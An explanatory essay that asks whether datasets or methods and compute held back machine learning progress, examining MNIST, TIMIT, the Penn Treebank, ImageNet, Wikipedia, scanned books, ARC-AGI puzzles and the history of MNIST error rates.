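# Datasets that existed long before the methods that used them well

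## What it means for data to hold back progress

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. For instance, a program can learn to read handwriting from thousands of images of digits, each labeled with the digit it shows. A collection of examples in a form that a program can learn from is called a dataset. Besides data, a machine learning result requires ideas (methods, model designs, training procedures and knowledge of which settings work) and compute (the number of arithmetic operations available for training).

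People disagree about which of these has been in shortest supply. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay for a general audience, names datasets as the likely bottleneck, and Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* traces the major advances in language models to new sources of data. If missing data delays advances, an advance should follow soon after the right dataset appears. Some of the field's best-known datasets don't fit this pattern. Researchers had the MNIST handwritten digits, the TIMIT speech recordings and the Penn Treebank of parsed sentences for well over a decade before neural networks, the family of programs behind today's AI, used them well. Wikipedia and millions of scanned books also existed for years before language models used such text well. The explanation is partly that something other than data was missing and partly that the release dates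 are misleading.

### Five datasets and their starting dates

MNIST, the simplest case, is a set of small grey images, 28 pixels by 28, each showing one handwritten digit. Burges, Cortes and LeCun made it from a larger handwriting collection from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Yadav and Bottou (2019) write in *Cold Case* that the set was already complete when Bottou joined the work in the summer of 1994. In NIST's version, Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high-school students had written the test digits, which were much harder to read. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups, then resized and centred every digit. They built 60,000 training images and 60,000 test images, but kept only 10,000 of the test set.

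That work turns raw material into a dataset, and it can leave much of the material out. *EMNIST* (2017), a paper that extends MNIST to letters, reports 402,953 digits in NIST's full collection, while MNIST contains 70,000.

Labelling was the laborious part of building datasets for speech and grammar. TIMIT contains 6,300 recordings, in which 630 Americans read ten sentences each. *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993) gives the total length as about five hours. Texas Instruments made the recordings, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supplied transcriptions that mark where each phone (speech sound) starts and stops. The manual for the disc, *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993), prints one transcription in full, for the sentence "She had your dark suit in greasy wash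 water all year". The opening "sh" runs from sample 7,470 to sample 9,840, which is about 0.15 seconds at 16,000 samples a second.

The Penn Treebank is a body of American English text in which every word is tagged with its part of speech and much of the text is bracketed to show how words group into phrases. Annotators corrected the output of a program. In an early trial by Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, correcting the tags took 20 minutes per 1,000 words, while tagging from scratch took 44. At the faster pace, the 4.9 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) that the project had tagged by November 1992 would take about 1,600 hours, not counting the bracketing. This labor helps explain why the project covered only part of the text at hand. *Treebank-2* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1995) reports that 2,499 *Wall Street Journal* stories were chosen for bracketing from a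 collection of 98,732.

Wikipedia needed no labels, but its launch date is a poor guide to when it became useful. The first edit dates from 15 January 2001, and a year later the English edition had 4.8 million words, about as many as the Treebank had tagged a decade earlier. *Four billion words and a few numbers* (AmericanLemming, 2021) gives 127 million words for January 2005 and 1.8 billion for January 2010. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that the count had passed five billion by December 2025.

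The starting date is hardest to set for digitized books. By October 2019, Google's scanning project was fifteen years old and had reached more than 40 million books, according to *15 years of Google Books* (Lee, 2019). *What Happened to Google's Effort to Scan Millions of University Library Books?* (Howard, 2017) describes a copyright fight that lasted years while the promised universal library failed to appear. Google began scanning Harvard's books in 2006, but Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues did not turn them into a public dataset until 2025, in *Institutional Books 1.0*, after retrieving the files from Google, cleaning up the text and checking the rights to each volume. Most researchers therefore could not use the scans for nineteen years. Counting the lag from the first scan would attribute to methods a delay caused partly by the law. Google itself presumably did not face the same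 barrier.

| Dataset | Release date | Size | Type of content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1994 | 60,000 training and 10,000 test images | Handwritten digits, each with its label | Yadav and Bottou |
| TIMIT | Prototype December 1988, full version October 1990 | 6,300 recordings, about 5 hours | Read speech, with the timing of every word and phone | Garofolo and colleagues |
| Penn Treebank | First phase November 1992, second release 1995 | 4.9 million tokens with tags, 2.9 million of them also with phrase brackets (1992) | News, government abstracts, manuals and other text, with grammatical labels | Marcus and colleagues |
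| Wikipedia (English) | January 2001, growing ever since | 1.8 billion words in 2010, over 5 billion in 2025 | Encyclopedia articles, no labels | AmericanLemming; Seets and colleagues |
| Digitized books | Google scans from about 2004, Harvard dataset 2025 | Over 40 million books; 983,004 volumes in the Harvard dataset | Text of scanned books, no labels | Lee; Cargnelutti and colleagues |

The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data, licenses TIMIT and the Treebank. The licence requirement limits access, though only slightly for university laboratories.

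### First use and best use

The lag between a dataset's release and its use depends on what counts as use. The *lag to first use* is the number of years from release to the first serious result by any method. The *lag to best use* runs from release to the result by a later method that clearly surpassed earlier methods on the same data.

The lag to first use and the lag to best use can differ by decades, and the long waits for these datasets are all in the second. Researchers were using the Treebank before its first phase ended, and Marcus and colleagues cite parsing and tagging projects from 1990 to 1992 that relied on it. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) recall that small neural networks were among the first programs tried on MNIST.

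A supporter and a critic of the "datasets come first" view can look at the same dataset and both find what they expect, depending on whether they measure the lag to its first use or to its best use. First use is easy to date, but the first result may be weak. Best use is closer to what people mean by an advance, but the lag grows whenever a better method appears, so we can identify the result that counts only in hindsight.

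### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large formula made of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve called an activation function. The units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. For MNIST, the inputs are the 784 pixel values of an image, and the last layer has ten units, one for each digit. The layers between the inputs and the last layer are *hidden layers*, and a network with many of them is *deep*. With one hidden layer of 100 units, an MNIST network has 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 weights, not counting an adjustable threshold in each unit. The largest network that Cireşan and colleagues trained had about 12 million weights.

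The weights start out as small random numbers, so at first the network's answers are worthless. Training then repeats a short cycle. The program feeds in an image and compares the ten outputs with the right answer, which gives an error. A procedure called backpropagation then computes, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. This rate of change is the weight's *gradient*. Finally the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

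$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \times \text{gradient}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. With a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02, and the error falls by about 0.04. The cycle runs through the whole dataset, often hundreds of times.

More hidden layers let a network build up more complicated functions, but for a long time researchers believed that such networks were too difficult to train to be practical. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains the main reason with a network that has a single unit in each layer. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards. The effect of the first unit's output $V_1$ on the last unit's output $V_L$ is a product with one factor for every layer in between:

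$$\frac{\partial V_L}{\partial V_1} = \prod_{\ell=2}^{L} w_\ell \, \sigma'(b_\ell)$$

In this formula $w_\ell$ is the weight going into layer $\ell$, $b_\ell$ is the sum that reaches the activation function there, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of that function. The traditional choice was the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 0.25. With weights of 1, each layer cuts the gradient to a quarter or less, so at most 1/1,024 of it remains after five layers and about a millionth after ten. The gradient stays near these limits only if every unit is near the middle of its curve. Where the input to a sigmoid is 5, the slope is below 0.007. The early layers therefore get almost no signal about how to change, and they stay close to their random starting values.

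Real layers have many units, so many paths lead back from the output. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds up their contributions. If each factor has size $\epsilon$ and each layer has $d$ units, the gradient $k$ layers back is of the order of $c^k$, where $c$ is at most about $\epsilon d$ and smaller if positive and negative terms cancel. Over ten layers, the gradient shrinks about a thousandfold if $c$ is 0.5 and grows about 58-fold if $c$ is 1.5, which makes training unstable. Taking bigger steps doesn't fix small gradients, because the layers near the output, where the gradients haven't shrunk much, then change too much.

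Researchers found better solutions. One was to replace the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so the slope no longer shrinks the product. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes ReLU as the default choice of practitioners. Another solution was to choose the size of the random starting weights so that $c$ stays near 1. These are rather small ideas, in the sense of "idea" used here.

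Cireşan and colleagues raised a second possibility, that deep networks might not really fail under plain backpropagation but "just need more training time". They pointed out that testing this on ordinary processors might take weeks or months. If longer training was enough, the missing input was compute. A larger dataset would have done little for this problem, because the factors that backpropagation multiplies together are just as small with a million images as with 60,000.

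### The binding constraint

Data held back progress at a given time if more data, with ideas and compute held fixed, would have improved results more than a similar increase in either of the other two. The input whose increase would have helped most is the *binding constraint*. It can change from one year to the next, and it depends on how the inputs work together.

A hypothetical laboratory has 6 units of data, 2 of ideas and 4 of compute. In the first case, the inputs are *substitutes*, so more of one makes up for less of another, and the laboratory's score is 3 × data + 2 × ideas + compute. In the second, they are *complements*, each of little use without the others, and the score is 10 times the smallest input.

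| Change | Score if substitutes | Score if complements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 20 |
| One more unit of data | 29 | 20 |
| One more unit of ideas | 28 | 30 |
| One more unit of compute | 27 | 20 |

If the inputs are substitutes, data is the binding constraint, even though the laboratory has more data than anything else. If they are complements, extra data adds nothing to the score, and ideas are the binding constraint. If ideas then rise to 4, they tie with compute as the smallest input, and the score stays at 40 unless both increase. In that case, no single input is holding back progress.

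In actual training, data and other inputs can be either substitutes or complements. Cireşan and colleagues stretched and rotated the MNIST images to make new ones, which substituted computation for collecting more handwriting. Deforming all 60,000 images took 93 seconds on an ordinary processor. Shrinking gradients are closer to a case of complements, because extra examples are of little use to layers that barely change.

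The example is also hard to apply because nobody can measure a unit of ideas. A more practical test is to pick a year and imagine replacing one input at a time with its later version: that year's methods with ten times the data, the same data with later methods, or the same data and methods on later computers. Whichever change helps most points to the binding constraint. Some of these changes can still be tested in real experiments, because the old datasets survive and old algorithms are easy to program again.

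### Reading a long lag

Suppose a new method gets far better results from a twenty-year-old dataset, using only the original examples. Then the dataset was not sufficient for the advance, given the ideas and compute of its release year. This conclusion doesn't hold if the later method also used other data, as when a network is trained on billions of words of other text before it is trained on the Treebank.

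More data might still have helped. If the invented laboratory's score were data × ideas × compute, a milder kind of complement, it would start at 6 × 2 × 4 = 48. One more unit of ideas would raise it to 72, and one more unit of data would raise it to 56, so ideas are binding. But with enough extra data, the laboratory could have passed 72 without a new idea. A long lag shows that the advance was possible without more data, but not whether more data would have brought it sooner.

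A dataset can also be small because something other than data was scarce. MNIST's makers had 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, and Yadav and Bottou suspect that the larger set was annoyingly slow to handle on the computers of the time. If they are right, limited computing power caused what now looks like a shortage of data. A shortage of data can also look like a shortage of ideas. Researchers learn which settings work partly by trying them, and they may have used some larger dataset to learn the tricks that later succeeded on TIMIT or MNIST. In that case, progress on the old dataset required an idea that itself depended on data from elsewhere.

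## Timelines that compare the ages of datasets and algorithms

The quickest way to look for the input that an advance had been missing is to compare the ages of its method and its dataset. If researchers had known the method for decades but the dataset had existed for only a year or two, the dataset seems to have been the missing input. In 2016 Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, made this comparison in Edge for six well-publicized advances.

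| Year | Advance | Key algorithm | Age (years) | Key dataset | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Human-level speech recognition | Hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout, an efficient search through possible moves | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
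| 2005 | Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages | 0 |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts, which combines specialized predictors | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and similar sites | 1 |
| 2014 | Google's GoogLeNet comes close to people at naming objects in photos | Convolutional neural network, which applies the same small set of weights all over an image | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labeled images | 4 |
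| 2015 | Google DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how much reward each action brings | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games | 2 |
| Mean | | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

The algorithms were, on average, almost seven times as old as the datasets. Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often go unused after publication until someone builds a large, high-quality dataset for them. If so, deliberate work on datasets might speed up breakthroughs about tenfold.

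### Checking the entries

With only six entries, the starting date chosen for one dataset can move the mean age by several years, as the Watson entry shows. Wissner-Gross counts algorithms from their first publication, but he counts Watson's text from its last update, in 2010, which makes it one year old. Counted from Wikipedia's launch in 2001, the text is 10 years old, and the mean age of the datasets rises from 2.7 to 4.2 years. Counted from 1971, when Project Gutenberg began digitizing books, the text is 40 years old and the mean is 9.2, about half the mean for the algorithms. The 1971 date is hard to defend, since Project Gutenberg began with a single document, and even 2001 is too early, because Wikipedia was tiny then. But an age of one year is right only if Watson needed the final year's edits to win, which seems unlikely.

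Dating the algorithms from their latest version changes the result even more. In every case except Deep Blue, the essay credits "a variant of" the older algorithm, and each variant has a later date than the original. GoogLeNet's design was new in 2014, and giving that entry an age of zero lowers the algorithms' mean age to 14 years. Under the extreme assumption that all five variants were new when they succeeded, the mean would be 2.3 years, and the algorithms would be younger on average than the datasets. There may be no single right date. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that algorithms mostly improve in small steps, which add up to a fairly smooth curve.

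Some entries have problems other than their dates. The essay describes the 1994 result as human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but the dataset it names consists of newspaper articles and other texts read aloud. Spontaneous speech is full of hesitations and false starts. Microsoft researchers didn't announce parity with human transcribers on telephone conversations until October 2016.

Deep Blue chose its moves mainly by search, using purpose-built chips that could examine roughly 200 million positions a second, and its makers worked with chess experts on its rules for judging positions. It didn't learn chess from the 700,000 games, which mostly influenced its openings by steering it toward moves that grandmasters had favored. A computer a hundred times slower would have weakened it a lot, probably much more than a smaller collection of games would have. So compute is the obvious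 candidate for the binding constraint here, and its absence from Wissner-Gross's comparison is a serious omission. In the six areas that Grace examined, gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware.

The Atari entry, the Arcade Learning Environment, is software for generating data rather than a dataset in the usual sense. It lets a program play old console games, most of them from the late 1970s and the 1980s. DeepMind's program made its own training examples by playing, about 38 days' worth for each game, so the amount of data depended on how long the computers ran.

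### How the choice of cases affects the averages

Even if every date is correct, a list of successes can't be used to estimate how long datasets usually take to lead to an advance, because it omits those that haven't led to one yet. Suppose researchers release ten datasets in one year, and two lead to an advance after two years and the other eight after twenty. Someone who lists the advances five years after the release will find a mean delay of two years, but the mean for all ten is 16.4 years. Wissner-Gross's six cases don't include MNIST, TIMIT or the Penn Treebank.

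Many datasets attract little work. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks (datasets with an agreed way of scoring programs) for language and computer vision. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. The study's database held about a third of all record-setting results, so the real share is probably higher, but many datasets would still never qualify for a list of breakthroughs.

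Hindsight also affects which dataset counts as the key one. Most advances draw on several datasets and several older methods. Suppose an advance uses $k$ datasets and $k$ methods, and all their ages are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 20 years. Then the average ages of the youngest and the oldest item in either group are

$$\text{youngest} = \frac{20}{k+1}, \qquad \text{oldest} = \frac{20k}{k+1}$$

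An author who chooses from six datasets and six methods each time, and always names the youngest dataset and the oldest method, will report average ages of 2.9 and 17.1 years, even if the datasets and methods are equally old on average. The averages in Wissner-Gross's essay are 2.7 and 18.2 years. The choice of cases alone can therefore produce a gap of about that size, though this doesn't show that he picked his cases this way.

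People often build a dataset because its task has started to look feasible. A short wait for a successful algorithm then reflects their good judgment about existing methods. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends making new tests difficult enough that the best current models score between 0.1% and 10%. Builders who follow this advice are fitting their datasets to current methods. The paper also relays a bolder suggestion from Ofir Press, the creator of a well-known programming test, to write questions so hard that even models three times as good would score zero.

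New datasets have become so common that almost any advance will come soon after the release of one. In Ott and colleagues' data, the number of benchmarks starts to climb in 2013. By 2020, researchers were reporting new results on 432 language benchmarks and 1,100 vision benchmarks.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

Data may still have been the missing input in some cases, and image recognition is the best candidate. In 2009 a group led by Fei-Fei Li published ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that paid online workers had sorted into thousands of categories. A yearly contest that began in 2010 used part of it. Programs had to choose which of 1,000 categories matched the object in a photo, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among their top five guesses. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won with an error rate of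 about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

ImageNet fits the "datasets come first" view well. AlexNet came three years after the dataset and was a convolutional network, a type that dated back to 1989. It had about 60 million weights, and the contest supplied 1.2 million labeled training images. Most earlier collections of labeled photos had only tens of thousands, and a network of AlexNet's size would probably have memorized those without learning much that carried over to new photos. The task still looked hard when Li's group built the dataset. Even in the 2010 contest, the best program got 28% of the photos wrong.

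Contestants already had the ImageNet photos in 2010 and 2011, but the winning error fell only from 28% to 26% between those contests. AlexNet added both compute and ideas. It trained on two GPUs for five to six days. It used ReLU units, which keep gradients from shrinking, and *dropout*, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Its training data also included shifted, mirrored and recolored copies of the photos, because the network memorized too much without them.

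The runner-up in 2012 used the same data with different methods and did much worse. More labeled photos may well have been what image recognition needed most before 2009, but they no longer were by 2011, because a change of methods and hardware cut the error by about ten points without any change in the data. Later contests support this, as GoogLeNet brought the error down to about 7% in 2014 with the same training photos, and the 2017 winner was below 3%.

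### New data or newly usable data

Wissner-Gross ended his essay by suggesting that the algorithms and hardware for human-level writing, for passing exams and even for the Turing test might already exist, and that only the right text might be missing. Language models have since learned to write at length and pass exams, but they used the transformer, a network design from 2017, and far more compute than anyone was using on text in 2016. In a 2025 article in Freethink, the AI researcher Jack Morris argues that the new design mattered less than the data. He ties each of four breakthroughs to a source of data that researchers were using at scale for the first time.

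| Breakthrough | Date | Source of data | Was the source new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | 2012 | ImageNet | Yes, from 2009 |
| Transformers and large language models | 2017–2018 | Text on the web | No, the web opened to the public in 1991 |
| Training on human feedback | 2022 | People's judgments of which text is good | The collected judgments were new |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer | No, compilers date from the 1950s |

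Morris thinks most of the ideas involved were old. The standard training objective for language models goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the kind of trial-and-error learning behind the last two breakthroughs goes back to 1992. He suggests that if the transformer hadn't existed, researchers would have found another design that could learn from the web.

Morris's main evidence is an experiment with a state-space model, a design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary. Researchers spent about a year adjusting it in hundreds of ways, and it ended up doing about as well as BERT, Google's 2018 transformer, when trained on the same data. Morris takes this as a hint that each dataset limits what any method can learn from it.

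Such a limit presumably exists, but two designs with the same score could both be far below it. Matching the score also took a year of work by people who already knew what BERT could do, and that work counts as ideas. So the experiment supports the narrower claim that modern researchers could have managed without the transformer. It doesn't show whether a method from 2005 would have learned as much from the same text.

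An older example supports Morris less than it first seems to, because the improvement in data depended on an idea. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the computer-vision researcher Alexei Efros recalls three algorithms for finding faces in photographs, all about equally good. He says the real breakthrough was training them on pictures without faces as well as pictures with them. Pictures without faces were never scarce, but researchers had not known that a program needed them.

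The web is a harder case for Morris. He writes that transformers "unlocked" training on the internet, just as AlexNet "unlocked" ImageNet. But ImageNet appeared only three years before AlexNet, while the web had held huge amounts of text for well over a decade before the transformer appeared in 2017. If nobody could make good use of that text without a new method, the method was scarcer than the data. Morris could rightly reply that pages scattered across the web aren't a dataset until someone downloads and sorts them, which took considerable work. But in his own account, the race to collect the web's text followed the transformer, presumably because researchers now had a model that justified the effort.

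Morris's forecast about video has the same problem. He expects Google to train models on YouTube videos as soon as models are efficient enough or computers powerful enough, but the data already exist. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 82 years of footage a day.

The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, from 2019, give another reason to doubt that data are all that matters. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that training on ever more text, which raised scores on most tests, did little for this one. Even in March 2026, language models did poorly on it if they had to answer without extra computation at test time. The winner of a 2020 contest solved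 about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search. In 2024, the best contest score reached 53.5% with a method that trains the model further during the test, and the first reasoning models also made a breakthrough on the puzzles at about that time.

Some of the later progress came from new data. The foundation believes that newer models had trained on many similar puzzles, perhaps ones that a model had generated, solved and checked. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model matched numbers to the correct colors, although nobody had told it which number stood for which color. But if models made many of those puzzles, the new data came from better methods and more compute.

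### How long tests last

Another kind of timeline starts from the tests and counts how long programs take to solve them. This avoids picking a key dataset in hindsight, though it still favors tests that became popular. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compared well-known benchmarks and found that models once took decades to surpass estimates of human performance, but by then often took just a few years. GLUE, a collection of language tests, was released in 2018. Its creators thought the methods of the day could not solve it, but within a year models had *saturated* it, meaning that their scores were too close to the top to tell them apart. Its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted no more than eighteen months, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026).

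The exact spans depend on what counts as solved. *Dynatask* (2022), for instance, gives only "several years" for MNIST and for Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. A high score can also overstate what a model has learned. Kiela and colleagues describe models that scored over 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get above 50% on examples that people had written to fool such models.

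Ott and colleagues took 1,079 records of benchmark scores, each with at least five successive bests over at least a year, and used a program to sort them into three groups by the shape of their progress. In 43% of the records, scores rose steadily. In 35%, they came close to their final level early and then barely moved. In the remaining 22%, they stayed flat for a while and then jumped. A long wait followed by a burst is therefore fairly common and not limited to a few famous datasets. The records run only from 2008 to mid-2021, so they could not show a wait of twenty years.

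By 2026, a test's age had become a weak guide to whether it was used up. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and asked whether the scores of the five best models were too close to separate. If $s_1$ is the best score, $s_5$ the fifth best and $n$ the number of questions, their index is

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

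An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. If the best model scores 90% on a test and the fifth best scores 86%, the index is 0.86 with 400 questions, so the test is highly saturated. With 10,000 questions, the same scores give an index of 0.47, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, including 42.9% of those under two years old and 54.5% of those over five. The difference isn't statistically significant. The study left out benchmarks without up-to-date scores, so some old tests that models solved long ago may be missing.

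The ARC puzzles show the speed-up within a single series. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few moves a program needs compared with people. People could solve all the games, while the best models scored below 1%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

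ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the next jump on September 3. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, with the same two features. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% on the adapted setup in mid-November. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also rose quickly, with the best contest score going from 24% to 91% in a year, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

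| Test | Released | Early score | Later score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 contest) | 53.5% (2024 contest) | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 contest) | 91% (2026 contest) | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% (March 2026) | 100% (November 2026, adapted setup) | *ARC-AGI-3*; TecStudio |

Between the two setups, GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from a change in how it kept track of its own work, with no additional training examples.

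The games in ARC-AGI-3 were used to measure models, and their designers tried to make them unlike any existing game. The models had acquired most of their skill from other data. A comparison in Wissner-Gross's style would still count ARC-AGI-3 in favor of datasets, because the dataset was eight months old and the transformer design was nine years old. But those eight months reflect how fast the models were improving, and are weak evidence of how long anyone had waited for the right dataset.

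## Handwritten digits: the error record on MNIST

The record of error rates on a single fixed dataset doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about which dataset was key. MNIST's images have not changed since 1994, so any fall in the error rate on its test digits comes from better methods, more compute or both. The lowest published error fell from 0.7% in 1995 to 0.23% in 2012.

### The shortage that led to MNIST

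MNIST's makers built it because they were short of data. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories had started with 1,200 digits written by twelve friends. Their programs soon read over 99% of the test digits correctly, so the researchers moved on to digits from handwritten zip codes, 7,064 for training and 2,007 for testing. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recalled in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995) that this left them "starved for training data". The test set was also too small, since an error rate of 3% meant only 60 wrong answers. The software that split the zip codes into digits had also mangled about 2% of the test digits, often beyond recognition.

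NIST then supplied two larger collections for a competition. Entrants trained their programs on Special Database 3, the census employees' digits, and NIST tested them on the students' digits, later called Special Database 1. Many programs had error rates under 1% on digits held back from the training collection but did much worse on the test. The Bell Labs group wanted training and test digits of the same kind, partly because its methods for choosing the size of a network assumed this. It put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of another 250 in the test set, then filled each set up to 60,000 with census digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges state in *The MNIST Database*, the web page that distributes the images, that no writer appears in both sets. Yadav and Bottou date the public release to 1998.

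### Good results from the start

The Bell Labs group published its first MNIST results in 1994, four years before that release, so there was no delay before the data was first used. The group's 1995 comparison included convolutional networks, which it named LeNet, and an early support vector machine (SVM), a method that separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each.

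| Method (1995) | Test error | Training time on a Sparc 10 workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no hidden layer | 8.4% | Half a day |
| Nearest neighbors: copy the label of the most similar training images | 2.4% | None |
| Plain network, 300 hidden units | 1.6% | 7 days |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 10 days |
| LeNet-4 | 1.1% | 14 days |
| LeNet-5, with distorted copies of the images | 0.9% | 20 days |
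| Three LeNet-4 networks combined, with distorted copies | 0.7% | 35 days |

The group put human error at about 0.2%. By 1998, LeNet-5 had an error rate of 0.95% when trained on the original images and 0.8% when distorted copies were added to the training set. The SVMs of the time ranged from 1.4% on the original images to 0.8% with distorted copies.

This first stage fits the "datasets come first" view fairly well. The group had designed LeNet-1, with about 3,000 weights, for the zip codes, and tests on MNIST showed that it was too small to make full use of 60,000 images. So the group designed LeNet-4 (17,000 weights) and LeNet-5 (60,000). But LeCun and colleagues say that five years earlier LeNet-5 would have needed several months of training and more data than they had. Around 1990, then, more data without more compute, or the reverse, would have done little for a network of that size.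 Data remained short even after MNIST existed, as LeNet-5's error in 1998 was still falling as its training set grew from 15,000 to 60,000 images.

### Distorted images and the 2003 record

The Bell Labs group made its distorted copies by shifting, scaling, rotating and skewing whole digits. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) added *elastic distortion*, which bends different parts of a digit in different ways.

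Their program draws a random horizontal and vertical shift for every pixel. It smooths the shifts so that neighboring pixels move together, then multiplies them by a constant that sets the strength. Each pixel takes its new grey level from the place its shift points to, which can fall between pixels. For example, suppose the place is halfway between two rows and three quarters of the way from one pixel to the next. If the two pixels have levels 3 and 7 in one row and 5 and 9 in the other, the levels at that point along the rows are 6 and 8, and the new level is halfway between them, at 7. The distorted digits look as if the writer's hand had made small uncontrolled movements.

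Simard and colleagues trained a plain network with one hidden layer of 800 units on MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% with the original training images, 1.1% with older kinds of distortion and 0.7% with elastic distortion. For a convolutional network, elastic distortion cut the error rate from 0.6% to a record 0.4%. They concluded that MNIST was too small for most algorithms to learn from properly.

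Some of the progress came without extra images. Trained on the same original images, a plain network with 1,000 hidden units misclassified 4.5% of the test digits in 1998, while the 800-unit network misclassified 1.6% in 2003. Simard and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from computers about 30 times faster than eight years before, which allowed hundreds of passes through the data, and from a different formula for the error, which made training faster. Small settings also mattered, since Yadav and Bottou could reproduce the 1.6% only by updating the weights after every five images or fewer.

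Few people were looking for such gains, because neural networks had gone out of fashion. Simard and colleagues mention that at a leading conference in 2000, papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

The record then hardly moved for seven years. In 2006 Ranzato and colleagues reached 0.39%, misclassifying one fewer test digit than the previous record, by pretraining the network one layer at a time. Other kinds of method were close behind. The table kept by LeCun and colleagues lists 0.56% for an SVM in 2002 and 0.52% for a nearest-neighbor method in 2007, both of which allowed for small distortions.

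### Plain networks on a graphics card

In 2010 an experiment by Cireşan and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of computing power. They went back to plain backpropagation, without pretraining or convolution, and trained five networks with two to nine hidden layers. The step size shrank from 0.001 to 0.000001 during training. The program distorted all 60,000 images afresh before every pass, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice. A GPU ran the training calculations about 40 times faster than the CPU in the same computer.

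The first four columns below are results from Cireşan and colleagues. The number in parentheses is the lowest test error at any point in training, which can't be identified without the test answers. The fifth column is the GPU time multiplied by 40. The sixth is the fifth multiplied by 20, because Cireşan and colleagues write that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried plain networks on MNIST.

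| Units in each hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Test error | GPU hours | Days on a 2008 processor | Years on one 20 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 500 | 1.34 | 0.49% (0.44%) | 23.4 | 39 | 2.1 |
| 1500, 1000, 500 | 3.26 | 0.46% (0.40%) | 44.2 | 74 | 4.0 |
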